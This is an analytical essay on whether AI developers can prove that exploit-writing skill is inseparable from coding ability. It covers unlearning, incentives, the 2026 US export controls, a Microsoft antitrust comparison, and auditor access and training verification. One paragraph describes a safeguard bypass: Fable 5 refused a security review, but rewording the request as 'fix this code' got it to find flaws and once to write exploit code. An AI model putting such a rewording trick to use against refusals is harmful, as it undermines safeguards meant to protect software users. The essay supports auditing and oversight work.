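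A developer could reply that exploit-writing may be unlike Perl or biology, and that the skill might be impossible to leave out as well as to remove. That may be true, but failed unlearning can't establish it, because the same methods also fail to remove knowledge of capital cities. A developer can justifiably say that it knows of no durable way to remove the skill from a finished model. That is a strong reason to look for dangerous skills earlier in training and to be cautious about releasing weights, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody could have built the model without the skill.

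Retraining an edited model on ordinary programming exercises may bring back its ability to write exploits. This could mean that the skill depends on general programming ability, or only that the edit was shallow and the exercises undid it, as harmless text did in the experiments by Łucki and colleagues. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester should also retrain the edited model on text unrelated to programming. If that restores the skill just as well, the recovery is not evidence of entanglement.

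### Small models and stand-ins

None of these studies removed exploit-writing from a model that was good at it. Proud and Fram's models had at most 8 billion parameters, Ronchetti's had three or four billion, and most of Lee and colleagues' were smaller still. Like the models in the filtering experiments, these are too weak to test on serious exploits. Nobody knows whether removal gets easier in larger models, which might store specialised skills more separately but might also keep more copies of them.

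Perl is probably easier to isolate than exploit-writing because, like Spanish in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, it has its own syntax. If current methods can't durably remove Perl, they will probably fail to remove exploit-writing too, whether or not that skill is inseparable.

There may be a way to remove exploit-writing that wouldn't work for Perl. Proud and Fram suggest breaking the links between the steps of a long attack, which might do less harm than deleting facts that defenders also need. They haven't tested this. A test should compare the edited model with a generally weaker one, in case the edit has just made the model worse at every long task.

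Proud and Fram wrote in November that open-weight models had not yet reached the level at which removing skills from the weights becomes critical. AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month make that claim hard to defend for cyberattacks. The model's weights are public and it is capable enough for a realistic experiment, so outsiders no longer have to rely on Perl, although few could afford to retrain a model that large.

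## Who gains from saying that a skill is inseparable?

Until someone runs the missing experiments, outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for where a dangerous skill came from and whether the developer could have left it out. Developers have money and reputation at stake in the answer, and so do some of their critics. The same company can even gain from calling a skill unavoidable in one product and saying it avoided that skill in another.

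### What the claim is worth to a developer

A developer that convinces people a skill is inseparable no longer has to explain why it left the skill in. It also avoids the work of trying to remove it and the risk of a weaker product. Bengio and colleagues note that limiting what a model can do may conflict with commercial aims.

The claim can also help a developer advertise its model. If exploit-writing comes from general improvements in coding and reasoning, a frightening exploit score suggests that the model is good at everything else too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself, though she was criticising the company's safety pledge, not its account of where its models' skills come from. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that Anthropic withheld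 its most powerful model and filed for a stock market listing within the same half-year. Those events are on record, but the idea that Anthropic withheld the model to impress investors is a guess.

If nobody can remove the skill, restricting access looks like the responsible choice. Anthropic did this when it gave the public Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic charged the same for both, so it didn't charge extra for the restricted model. The restrictions also had drawbacks for the company. Fable 5's classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests, and Anthropic required customers of both models to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

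### The export controls of June 2026

A reputation for building dangerous models can also lead the government to restrict them. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the two models, the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of them. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

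Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. For years the Commerce Department had told companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. For this step, it relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have been concerned only with the models' offensive capabilities, but the licence requirement applied to each whole model, and customers who had never asked about security also lost Fable 5.

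The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had refused to review flawed code for security issues. When the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, which required finding the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

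Anthropic now had a strong incentive to play down what its model had done. It reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

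According to Fortune (2026), the argument about other models did not persuade officials. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one official said the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. Anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration, the official said. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own publicity about its model's cyber skills had alarmed the administration. Anthropic could consistently say that Mythos 5 was exceptional and that Amazon's technique had exposed nothing exceptional, but officials seem to have given more weight to the first claim.

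No public account says that the inseparability claim led to the controls, but the two are logically connected. If a developer can't remove a skill from a model, a worried government can only trust the safeguards or control the whole model. In this case the government controlled the whole model, then went back to trusting the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

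The government may have had its own motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out. The Commerce Department had not published its order or its reasons, so outsiders could not check that suspicion.

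### It also pays to have left the skill out

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic avoided training on cyber tasks, had lighter safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Like earlier Opus models, Opus 5 also did not have the 30-day data rule for general users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that rule carried "real costs" with Fable 5's customers.

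A company that sells coding help benefits a good deal from fewer interruptions. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 handed requests to another model in under 5% of sessions, for all reasons combined. If cybersecurity had caused all of these handoffs, an 85% cut would have brought the share below 0.75%. This is a rough estimate, because a session can include several interventions and Anthropic had since made Fable 5's classifiers stricter.

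Some of the drop comes from Anthropic permitting more, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how much of the skill is missing from Opus 5. Opus 5's classifiers let it search source code for flaws, but they still block exploit-writing, penetration testing (simulated attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses) and searches of finished programs whose source code isn't available. The figure does document a commercial reward: Anthropic offered a less restricted product and justified it partly by saying that the model was less dangerous.

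Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gave it a different reason to advertise that it had removed security data from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws.

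Moonshot must have begun filtering its data before the draft appeared, because a week is too short for the training and testing involved. It may have known the draft was coming and wanted to please Beijing, or it may only have noticed later that its work had become useful publicity. Moonshot also benefited from the filter's limited effect, because it could present the model as responsible while reporting an exploit score far above its predecessor's.

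### What defenders would lose

A developer can point to real demand for security skill. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She argued that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need it to fix bugs, explain the fixes and test them. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but it admitted that the new classifier would stop more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

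Her argument is strongest for finding flaws, since a model can't repair a flaw it hasn't found. It is weaker for writing exploits, which Anthropic blocks in Opus 5 for ordinary customers, with a separate programme for security professionals who need fewer restrictions. The company evidently thinks most customers can do without that skill, but some defenders need it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that many organisations can't afford to hire experts to attack their own networks, and that AI could make such tests affordable.

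Defenders also need help with patching. Open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they can't write patches fast enough, and a serious flaw found by the model takes about two weeks to patch on average. For those maintainers, a model that found and repaired flaws but couldn't attack would still be very useful. So defenders' demand gives a developer a good reason to keep flaw-finding and a narrower reason to keep exploit-writing in a version for specialists, but neither reason shows whether the developer could build a model without exploit-writing.

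### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

Amazon's researchers may have had mixed motives, but Fable 5 did what they said it did, and Anthropic confirmed it. A developer that gains from an inseparability claim may likewise be telling the truth. A motive affects how much we should learn from hearing the claim:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a skill is inseparable, and the developer would call it inseparable 90% of the time if it were. If the developer would make the same claim only 20% of the time when it was false, the claim raises the probability to about 82%. If the developer would make it 80% of the time when it was false, because it is so convenient, the probability rises only to about 53%. A strong motive to make the claim can therefore leave the developer's statement as almost no evidence,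 but it doesn't lower the probability below the original 50%.

Anyone who uses a claim about separability to ask for something should therefore have to prove it. If a developer asks a regulator to accept safeguards on the grounds that removal is impossible, it should supply the evidence, especially since it has the training data and the saved versions of the model. The same applies to a developer that wants lighter rules because it left a skill out. Critics who want the government to require removal should have to show that it can be done without unacceptable drawbacks.

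When a developer already has the results, its failure to publish them can also count as evidence. Moonshot trained versions of K3.1 Pro with and without the security data, so outsiders may fairly wonder why it hasn't published general scores for both. They can't draw the same inference about a developer that would need to spend millions on a new training run to get such scores.

### The browser that Microsoft said it could not remove

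American courts have dealt with a similar dispute about ordinary software. In 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting the monopoly of its operating system, Windows. Microsoft included its own web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and did not let computer makers remove it. This discouraged them from installing a rival browser, Netscape Navigator, because they would have had to support both. Microsoft said that the browser and Windows were technically inseparable. The Justice Department said this claim was inconsistent with the existence of a program that separated them.

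Edward Felten, a professor who testified for the government, had written that program. It changed or deleted enough of Windows 98 to stop the browser from running. He had listed 21 ways to start browsing the web in Windows 98, and none of them worked after he ran the program on a computer with no other software. The trial judge found that Windows then needed about 20% less memory and ran slightly faster.

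Microsoft replied that Felten had only hidden the browser, since almost all of its code was still on the disk. James Allchin, a senior executive, showed in a video that adding an entry to the Windows settings would bring the browser back. A Microsoft lawyer then had Felten demonstrate another way to restore it. AI researchers would call these recovery tests, and Felten's removal failed both.

The judge still sided with Felten. He thought the demonstrations showed only that Felten did not know every way to start the browser. Microsoft knew its own product and, in his view, could easily write a better removal program. He also rejected Microsoft's definition of removal. He reasoned that a program does nothing unless the computer runs its code, so preventing the code from running was enough.

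He also found that Microsoft had deliberately intertwined the products. It had supplied the first version of Internet Explorer for Windows 95 on a separate disk, and users could easily uninstall it. Later Microsoft put browser routines into the same files as routines that Windows needed, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. Allchin had written to a colleague that "we must leverage Windows more" to beat Netscape.

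Microsoft said it had combined the products to meet customers' needs and had planned to do so before Netscape existed. On appeal, it argued that web browsing and other parts of Windows used the same code, not just the same files. In 2001 the appeals court noted that the witnesses had contradicted one another and let the judge's finding stand. It agreed that mixing the code was illegal, because this harmed competition and Microsoft had not supported its general claims of benefits. But it threw out other parts of the judgment, including the order to split the company in two.

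Microsoft did better when the courts decided on a remedy. Several states wanted it to offer versions of Windows without the code for the browser and other built-in programs. An expert report for Microsoft argued that this was technically infeasible and that Felten's experiments did not prove otherwise. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004) upheld a lower court's refusal to require such versions. The lower court had found that the states offered no reasonable way to tell which code belonged to the operating system. It had also heard that their plan could produce more than 1,000 versions of Windows and would harm other companies' programs. Microsoft only had to let computer makers and users remove access to the built-in programs.

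The states' plan covered far more software than Felten's program did, so the later ruling does not show that he was wrong. Microsoft lost its argument that people could not have Windows without a working browser, but it did not have to take the code out.

### Where the comparison with a trained model fails

Removing access solved the problem with Internet Explorer because computer makers wanted to avoid supporting it, and nobody was trying to restore it. But an attacker who downloads an open-weight model will try to restore a missing skill. The judge's definition of removal therefore suits a closed model, whose developer can control what runs, much better than an open one.

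Windows was also made up of routines that people had written, and Microsoft's engineers could read them and trace what each one did. A trained model has no file of exploit-writing routines, and researchers still struggle to find where a model stores even simple facts. Microsoft's argument about shared code is more plausible for a model than it was for Windows, because the same weights contribute to many tasks.

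Felten needed only a copy of Windows and some skill. An outsider can't do the same with a closed model. They could edit an open one, but retraining it would take a great deal of money. There is also no public evidence, like Allchin's messages, that an AI developer tied a dangerous skill to general ability on purpose. Anthropic tries to block exploit-writing in its public models, whereas Microsoft wanted people to use its browser.

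The judge's way of deciding whether the products could be separated does carry over. He had plenty of evidence about Microsoft's motives, but he relied on a working program. Although Felten's program was an imperfect prototype, the judge gave it more weight than Microsoft's assurances because the company could have built a better one.

### Which statements deserve more trust

People usually give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, but this is hard to apply to developers because they have several interests at once. Anthropic admitted that Opus 5 became much better at cyber tasks although it had avoided training the model on them. The admission makes Opus 5 harder to sell as safe, but it also supports Anthropic's older account of how Mythos Preview got its skills. A developer that said it could have left exploit-writing out with little loss, and chose not to,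 would be speaking much more clearly against its interest.

Whether a developer made a sacrifice by issuing a statement also depends on what it expected at the time. Anthropic lost 18 days of Fable 5 sales partly because its warnings had alarmed officials, but the warnings weren't a sacrifice if Anthropic didn't expect the controls.

Outsiders can judge a number published in advance more easily than a motive. Anthropic's 85% was a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. A developer could make a similar forecast about inseparability, for example that training without security data until the exploit score fell below 20% would also lower the score on a named coding test by at least ten points. If the coding score fell by only two points, the developer could not then decide that two points was a serious loss.

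Statements also deserve more trust when other people can test them. Moonshot published its weights, which allowed AISI to measure how well the filtered model could still attack a network. After the export controls, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Both steps help outsiders learn what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. But an inseparability claim is about how the model compares with a version trained differently, and neither step lets outsiders make that comparison.

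## What would outside auditors need access to?

The access auditors need depends on which claim they are checking: that the skill emerged without training aimed at it, that no choice of training data could have kept it out, or that nobody can remove it now. Even months of testing a developer's model may not show how it would have turned out without attack material in its training.

| Access | What an auditor could test | What would remain unknown |
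|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether safeguards block attack requests | Whether the model has the skill |
| Model with safeguards off | How strong its attack skill and general ability are | Where the skill came from |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a skill that seems absent comes back, and which data bring it back | Whether the developer could have kept it out from the start |
| Weights and activations | The removal claim, by trying to edit the skill out | If every edit fails, whether another method would work |
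| Lists of training data and reinforcement-learning tasks | The emergence claim | How much the listed material contributed |
| Paired checkpoints | The filtering claim, for the material left out | Whether an earlier or wider filter would remove more |
| Computing power for a small matched pair | The filtering claim, without relying on the developer's own run | Whether the result holds for the largest models |

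These kinds of access can't be ranked neatly from shallow to deep. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or fine-tuning, and white-box access opens up the model's internal workings. The paper classes access to saved versions from different points in training as black-box. An auditor could therefore measure how much of the skill was lost (r) and how much general ability was lost with it (c) without seeing the weights. Full access to the weights of one finished model is much more intrusive, but it mainly helps to test the removal claim.

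Saved versions from a single training run are only a partial substitute for paired checkpoints. A later version has had more training of every kind, so a jump in its exploit score may not come from the attack tasks. If the developer mixed those tasks with ordinary coding, no saved version will have been trained on just one of the two, so someone has to train a second branch.

Charnock and colleagues also describe three levels of disclosure about training data. At the lowest, the developer names the topics it excluded, and an auditor learns little more than from the statement "we did not train on cybersecurity." The middle level includes an estimate of how much dual-use material got past the filters, which an auditor needs to judge how much that material has distorted an experiment. At the highest, the auditor can run controlled searches of the data.

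### Why behaviour cannot show how a model was trained

Two hypothetical models each write a working exploit half the time. Both were pretrained on many published exploits. In reinforcement learning, the first had no exploit tasks but learned to use those exploits through ordinary coding practice, while the second had 500 exploit tasks among a million coding tasks. Only the first developer can truthfully say that it did not explicitly train the skill, but the two models may give much the same answers to any test.

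The difference in data could be as small as the 486 practice sessions in Zhuo and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues showed with copied models that matching answers provide little evidence of how each model reached them.

An auditor might test for memorisation by checking whether the model can recite a private attack exercise word for word. If it can, the exercise was almost certainly in its training data. The model may also have trained on exercises it can't recite, because reinforcement learning rewards success and doesn't require the model to learn the text of the task.

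Auditors could settle the matter with fairly ordinary records: a list of the reinforcement-learning tasks and how many times the model attempted each, the sources of the mid-training text, the name of any model that wrote synthetic text, and test scores from versions saved before and after each training stage. They may learn the most from the programs that score the tasks. An exercise filed under "debugging" is an attack task if its scoring program rewards the model for reading a secret from another process's memory.

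The auditor needs to search the whole register with her own classifier, then read samples of the tasks it flagged and the tasks it passed. A random sample of the register wouldn't be enough. If she reads 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no attack tasks, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand tasks in the register are attacks. But a register of a million tasks could still contain nearly 1,000 of them, about twice the number of sessions Zhuo and colleagues used.

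### Checking that the records are true

A developer could deceive an auditor by handing over an incomplete register. Researchers have worked for several years on ways to check such records against the model.

Auditors could repeat parts of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the developer saves its training settings, the order of its data and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier picks a few segments, starts from the saved version at the beginning of each, trains on the listed data and checks that the result matches the next saved version. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. However, large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, so the check must allow some error, and a small amount of undeclared data might go undetected within that margin.

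Auditors would also need to check the starting point of the training run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data before beginning its declared run, and every later segment would still pass verification. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers a partial remedy, which is to have the developer commit to the run's random seed in advance. The paper also introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of its tests uses the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a saved version doesn't do unusually well on the data the developer says it had just used, the record is suspect.

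That test is better at confirming declared data than at finding undeclared data, which is the harder problem and the one that matters for "did not explicitly train". Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to solve it by producing a certificate while training is under way. At every step, their software records fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update. To fingerprint a matrix of weights θ, it calculates

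s = θQ

where Q is a fixed matrix with fewer columns than θ, and then condenses s into a short code. Each record also depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The software repeats a random share of the steps to check that the declared data and training method really produce the recorded change.

If a developer falsifies k steps and the software repeats each step with probability p, the chance that it repeats at least one false step is

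1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Liu and Sharma repeated 1% of training steps and almost always detected added, removed and substituted data, at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. They spread the altered data evenly through training, and a short burst would be harder to catch. At 32 sessions per step, Zhuo and colleagues' 486 sessions would fill about 15 steps. If an auditor could detect them only by repeating one of those steps, a 1% check would catch them about 14% of the time and a 10% check about 79% of the time. An auditor would therefore have to repeat more steps to find a small amount of attack training than a large amount.

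With the certificate, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These increases are small, but leading models are far larger. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, though a well-funded company might be able to.

Even if a certificate is accurate, someone has to read and classify the declared data, because the certificate does not show that they are harmless. An auditor can use Liu and Sharma's method to check whether a particular text was in the training data, but the method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded exploit guide.

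Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory let an auditor check facts about the data without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of a calculation on the data, such as the number of documents that a security classifier flags. But proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving what it answered. Liu and Sharma cite one method for proving training that takes a little under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters, and they consider this family of methods usually too slow to be practical.

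All this has to begin before or during training. For a model that already exists, such as Mythos Preview, an auditor would have to rely on saved versions, ordinary logs and interviews with the people who built the training tasks.

### From black-box audits to levels of assurance

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of leading private models could mostly just send requests and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was too little, because there are far too many possible inputs to test, the auditor's choice of questions biases the result, and a developer that knows the questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying fault. They asked for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In their comparison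 of techniques, even unrestricted access to the weights doesn't let an auditor evaluate the training data or methods, which would limit an auditor checking an inseparability claim.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more credit to black-box tests, arguing that they should be the minimum because they show how the actual system behaves and work the same way whatever is inside it. The two positions are compatible for testing inseparability, because the most useful measurement is a black-box test of two models with known training.

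By 2026 the discussion had moved on to how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Relevant access | Could it check "did not explicitly train"? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests to several versions of a model; company statements about training | No, the auditor takes the statements on trust | $300,000–600,000 |
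| 2 | Samples of training logs; parts of the training data | Partly, if the samples are representative and the company is honest | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Weights, training data, detailed logs and records of computing use | Yes, apart from very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Yes, even if the company is trying to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

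The third column applies their levels to this claim. In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately, and that the third might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. At the higher levels, auditors would also compare a company's total computing use with its declared training runs. This comparison could expose a large secret run, but not a few hundred attack exercises, which would use too little computing power to notice.

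### What outsiders get now

Outside testers of closed models mostly get the second row of the access table, the model with safeguards off, and often only briefly. AISI tests some models with safety filters disabled, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR, another evaluator, tested an OpenAI model, it had only OpenAI's assurance that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Government testers can measure exploit-writing in some detail, as UK AISI and CAISI did for the open-weight Kimi K3. To test an inseparability claim, they would also need a version of the same model with different training.

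OpenAI may soon offer something closer to this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that outsiders will be able to assess models before training finishes. If they can test several versions, they could track how both exploit-writing and coding skills change from one version to the next. As of September, though, OpenAI had not named a partner or set terms of access.

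The European Union has gone furthest in setting written terms for access. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. The evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which may include its activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data and enough time, usually at least 20 working days. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which helps keep the tests private.

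A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code requires much of the access only "as appropriate". It addresses how dangerous a model is, so those terms don't require a company to show that it could not have left a skill out, or to train a second version for comparison.

On 2 August 2026, the EU gained powers to enforce its AI rules. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI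 Office's first requests for information*. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), so it would probably need outside help with an audit involving months of training records.

The EU's AI Office is considering "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators would have employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over a long period. On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the subject. The workshop's questions include whether evaluators should see training data and be told about new training methods, and whether they may publish which access the company refused. An embedded evaluator could watch a developer choose its reinforcement-learning tasks, which would be far more informative than a list supplied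 afterwards.

Brundage and colleagues point to two US state measures, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose risk categories largely match those they want auditors to examine. Their main proposal is a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, with the power to withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy for uses such as health and defence. These proposals could produce competent and independent auditors, but an audit of an inseparability claim would still depend on what the developer agreed to train and disclose.

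### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to be careful with access, because anyone who stole the weights of a leading model could run it without safeguards. But the most useful test, comparing two versions, needs only requests and answers, so the weights can stay with the developer. For tests that do need internal access, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or use an interface that runs their calculations on the developer's servers. They compare this with nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into facilities run by others. An interface still carries some risk, since Charnock and colleagues note that detailed output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design.

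**Trade secrets** are a harder problem. A list of reinforcement-learning tasks would show competitors how a company makes its models good at their work. An auditor who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams for each client would help, and Casper and colleagues rightly note that employees may be a greater risk, since companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

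Auditors may not need to take the list off site, or even see most of it. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors write and debug their tests on mock data, then submit them to run on the real data. An auditor could develop a classifier for attack tasks this way and receive only counts and a small sample to read on site.

Auditors also need to keep their private tests secret, because a developer that sees them can train for them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial in a cryptographically secure environment. Abdullahi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*, explains that the aim was to protect both the test questions and the model's weights. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model. Exploit tests would probably be harder to seal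 off than a list of questions, because the model needs to run programs and use tools for hours.

Hazardous data call for different precautions in biology and security. In biology, auditors could ask for counts without handling the dangerous papers. In security, sharing published exploits with an auditor adds little risk, but a private test built from undiscovered flaws in real software would be dangerous if it leaked. The auditor can instead plant new flaws in private copies of programs, or use real flaws that the software's maintainers are about to fix.

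Cost is the most serious objection for the largest models. A few million dollars for an audit is little compared with a leading developer's spending, but repeating the developer's reinforcement learning may cost much more. Auditors could reasonably start with a smaller model from the same family and ask for a full-sized pair only if the result is promising. The developer can run the training itself if the auditor approves the filter and spot-checks the run. Without that supervision, a developer that wanted the removal to fail could use a bad filter.

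### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer says its new closed model can write exploits because it codes well, and that leaving out the exploit-writing skill would have made it a much worse programmer. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer and the auditor first restate the claim so that a test could refute it: no change to mid-training and reinforcement learning can remove half of the model's exploit-writing skill without lowering its coding or debugging score by at least five points. They set the reference score for r at zero, which favours the developer, and agree to report flaw-finding separately. The thresholds in companies' safety policies would be little use here. In the Frontier Model Forum's list, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI each have a threshold that combines discovering flaws with exploiting them, and several thresholds depend on words like "significant",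 which the forum admits nobody has defined precisely.

The auditor then builds private tests. For exploit-writing, she prepares 300 flaws and gives the model a working crash for each, so that a model that is poor at finding flaws can still show how well it writes exploits. Three hundred is more than the roughly 210 tasks needed to detect a ten-point difference near the top of the scale. For flaw-finding, she uses 300 programs with planted flaws and 300 without, so that a model can't score well by reporting a flaw everywhere. She blocks all network access and tries the tests on older models to check that the tests are neither too easy nor too hard.

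The general tests have to be larger. To show that a loss is under five points, the auditor needs a margin of error well below five points. The margin is about seven points with 300 tasks, and about three with 2,000 tasks each for coding and debugging. Running that many long software projects is too expensive, so she reports their results separately, with a wide margin of error.

Next, the developer returns to a version saved before mid-training and trains two branches from it. One follows the original recipe. The other, the filtered branch, replaces the security text and attack tasks with ordinary code and coding tasks, so both get the same amount of training. The auditor reads samples of what the filter removed and what it kept. She also tests an older, weaker model from the same family that matches the filtered branch at writing exploits.

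| Test | Original recipe | Filtered branch | Weaker sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | 60% | 21% | 21% |
| Finding flaws | 74% | 71% | 55% |
| Ordinary coding | 71% | 70% | 56% |
| Debugging and patching | 68% | 66% | 51% |

For exploit-writing, r is 0.65, with a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.72. The loss is one point in coding and two points in debugging, but could be as much as 3.8 and 4.9 points respectively, the latter just inside the limit. These intervals account for the number of tasks but not for random variation between training runs, so the auditor would ideally have the developer train each branch twice.

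The auditor then tests how easily the filtered branch recovers the skill. The auditor briefly retrains three copies, one on unrelated text, one on ordinary programming and one on exploits, and they score 21%, 25% and 49% on the exploit tests. Brief training on ordinary programming therefore restores little of the skill. Training on exploits restores most of it, which would matter mainly if the developer published the weights. The auditor also repeats the exploit tests with web access.

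The developer and the auditor agreed before the first test how they would read the results:

| Attack skill removed | General ability lost | Further check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or more | Under 5 points | Beats the weaker sibling, and ordinary programming does not restore the skill | Claim refuted for this skill |
| Half or more | Under 5 points | Ordinary programming restores the skill, but unrelated text does not | Claim partly supported, because normal training brings the skill back |
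| Half or more | 5 points or more | Beats the weaker sibling | Skill partly separable; report the loss |
| Half or more | 5 points or more | No better than the weaker sibling | This attempt supports the claim |
| Less than half | Under 5 points | None | Undecided; filter more and repeat |
| Less than half | 5 points or more | The same method has cleanly removed a harmless skill | This attempt supports the claim |

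If an interval crosses one of the limits, the auditor runs more tasks before deciding. If the developer refuses a record without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For a claim like this one, that should mean reporting that the developer has not supported it, not that it is false.

In the example, the exploit-writing result falls in the first row, so the developer's claim about that skill fails. Flaw-finding falls in the fifth row, because its score dropped by only three points and little else dropped either. The developer may still be right that flaw-finding comes with good programming, and the next step would be to try a wider filter.

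### What outsiders can do with open weights

When a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can do much of this without permission. They can build private tests, try to make the model unlearn the skill, and run recovery tests. With a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks, they don't have to remove the safeguards first.

Outside researchers can also make their own pair of models by adding material that the developer would leave out. They would train one copy of an open model on exploit tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary coding. If the first copy became much better at exploits and no better at anything else, the exploit tasks evidently contributed little to general ability. This would test only late training, because both copies would share the same pretraining. It would also produce a model that is better at attacking computers, so the researchers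 should keep its weights private.

Open weights don't include the list of training tasks, the order of the data or the versions the developer saved during training. Without these, outsiders can't check whether the developer trained the skill deliberately, and they can't rebuild the version it chose not to release.
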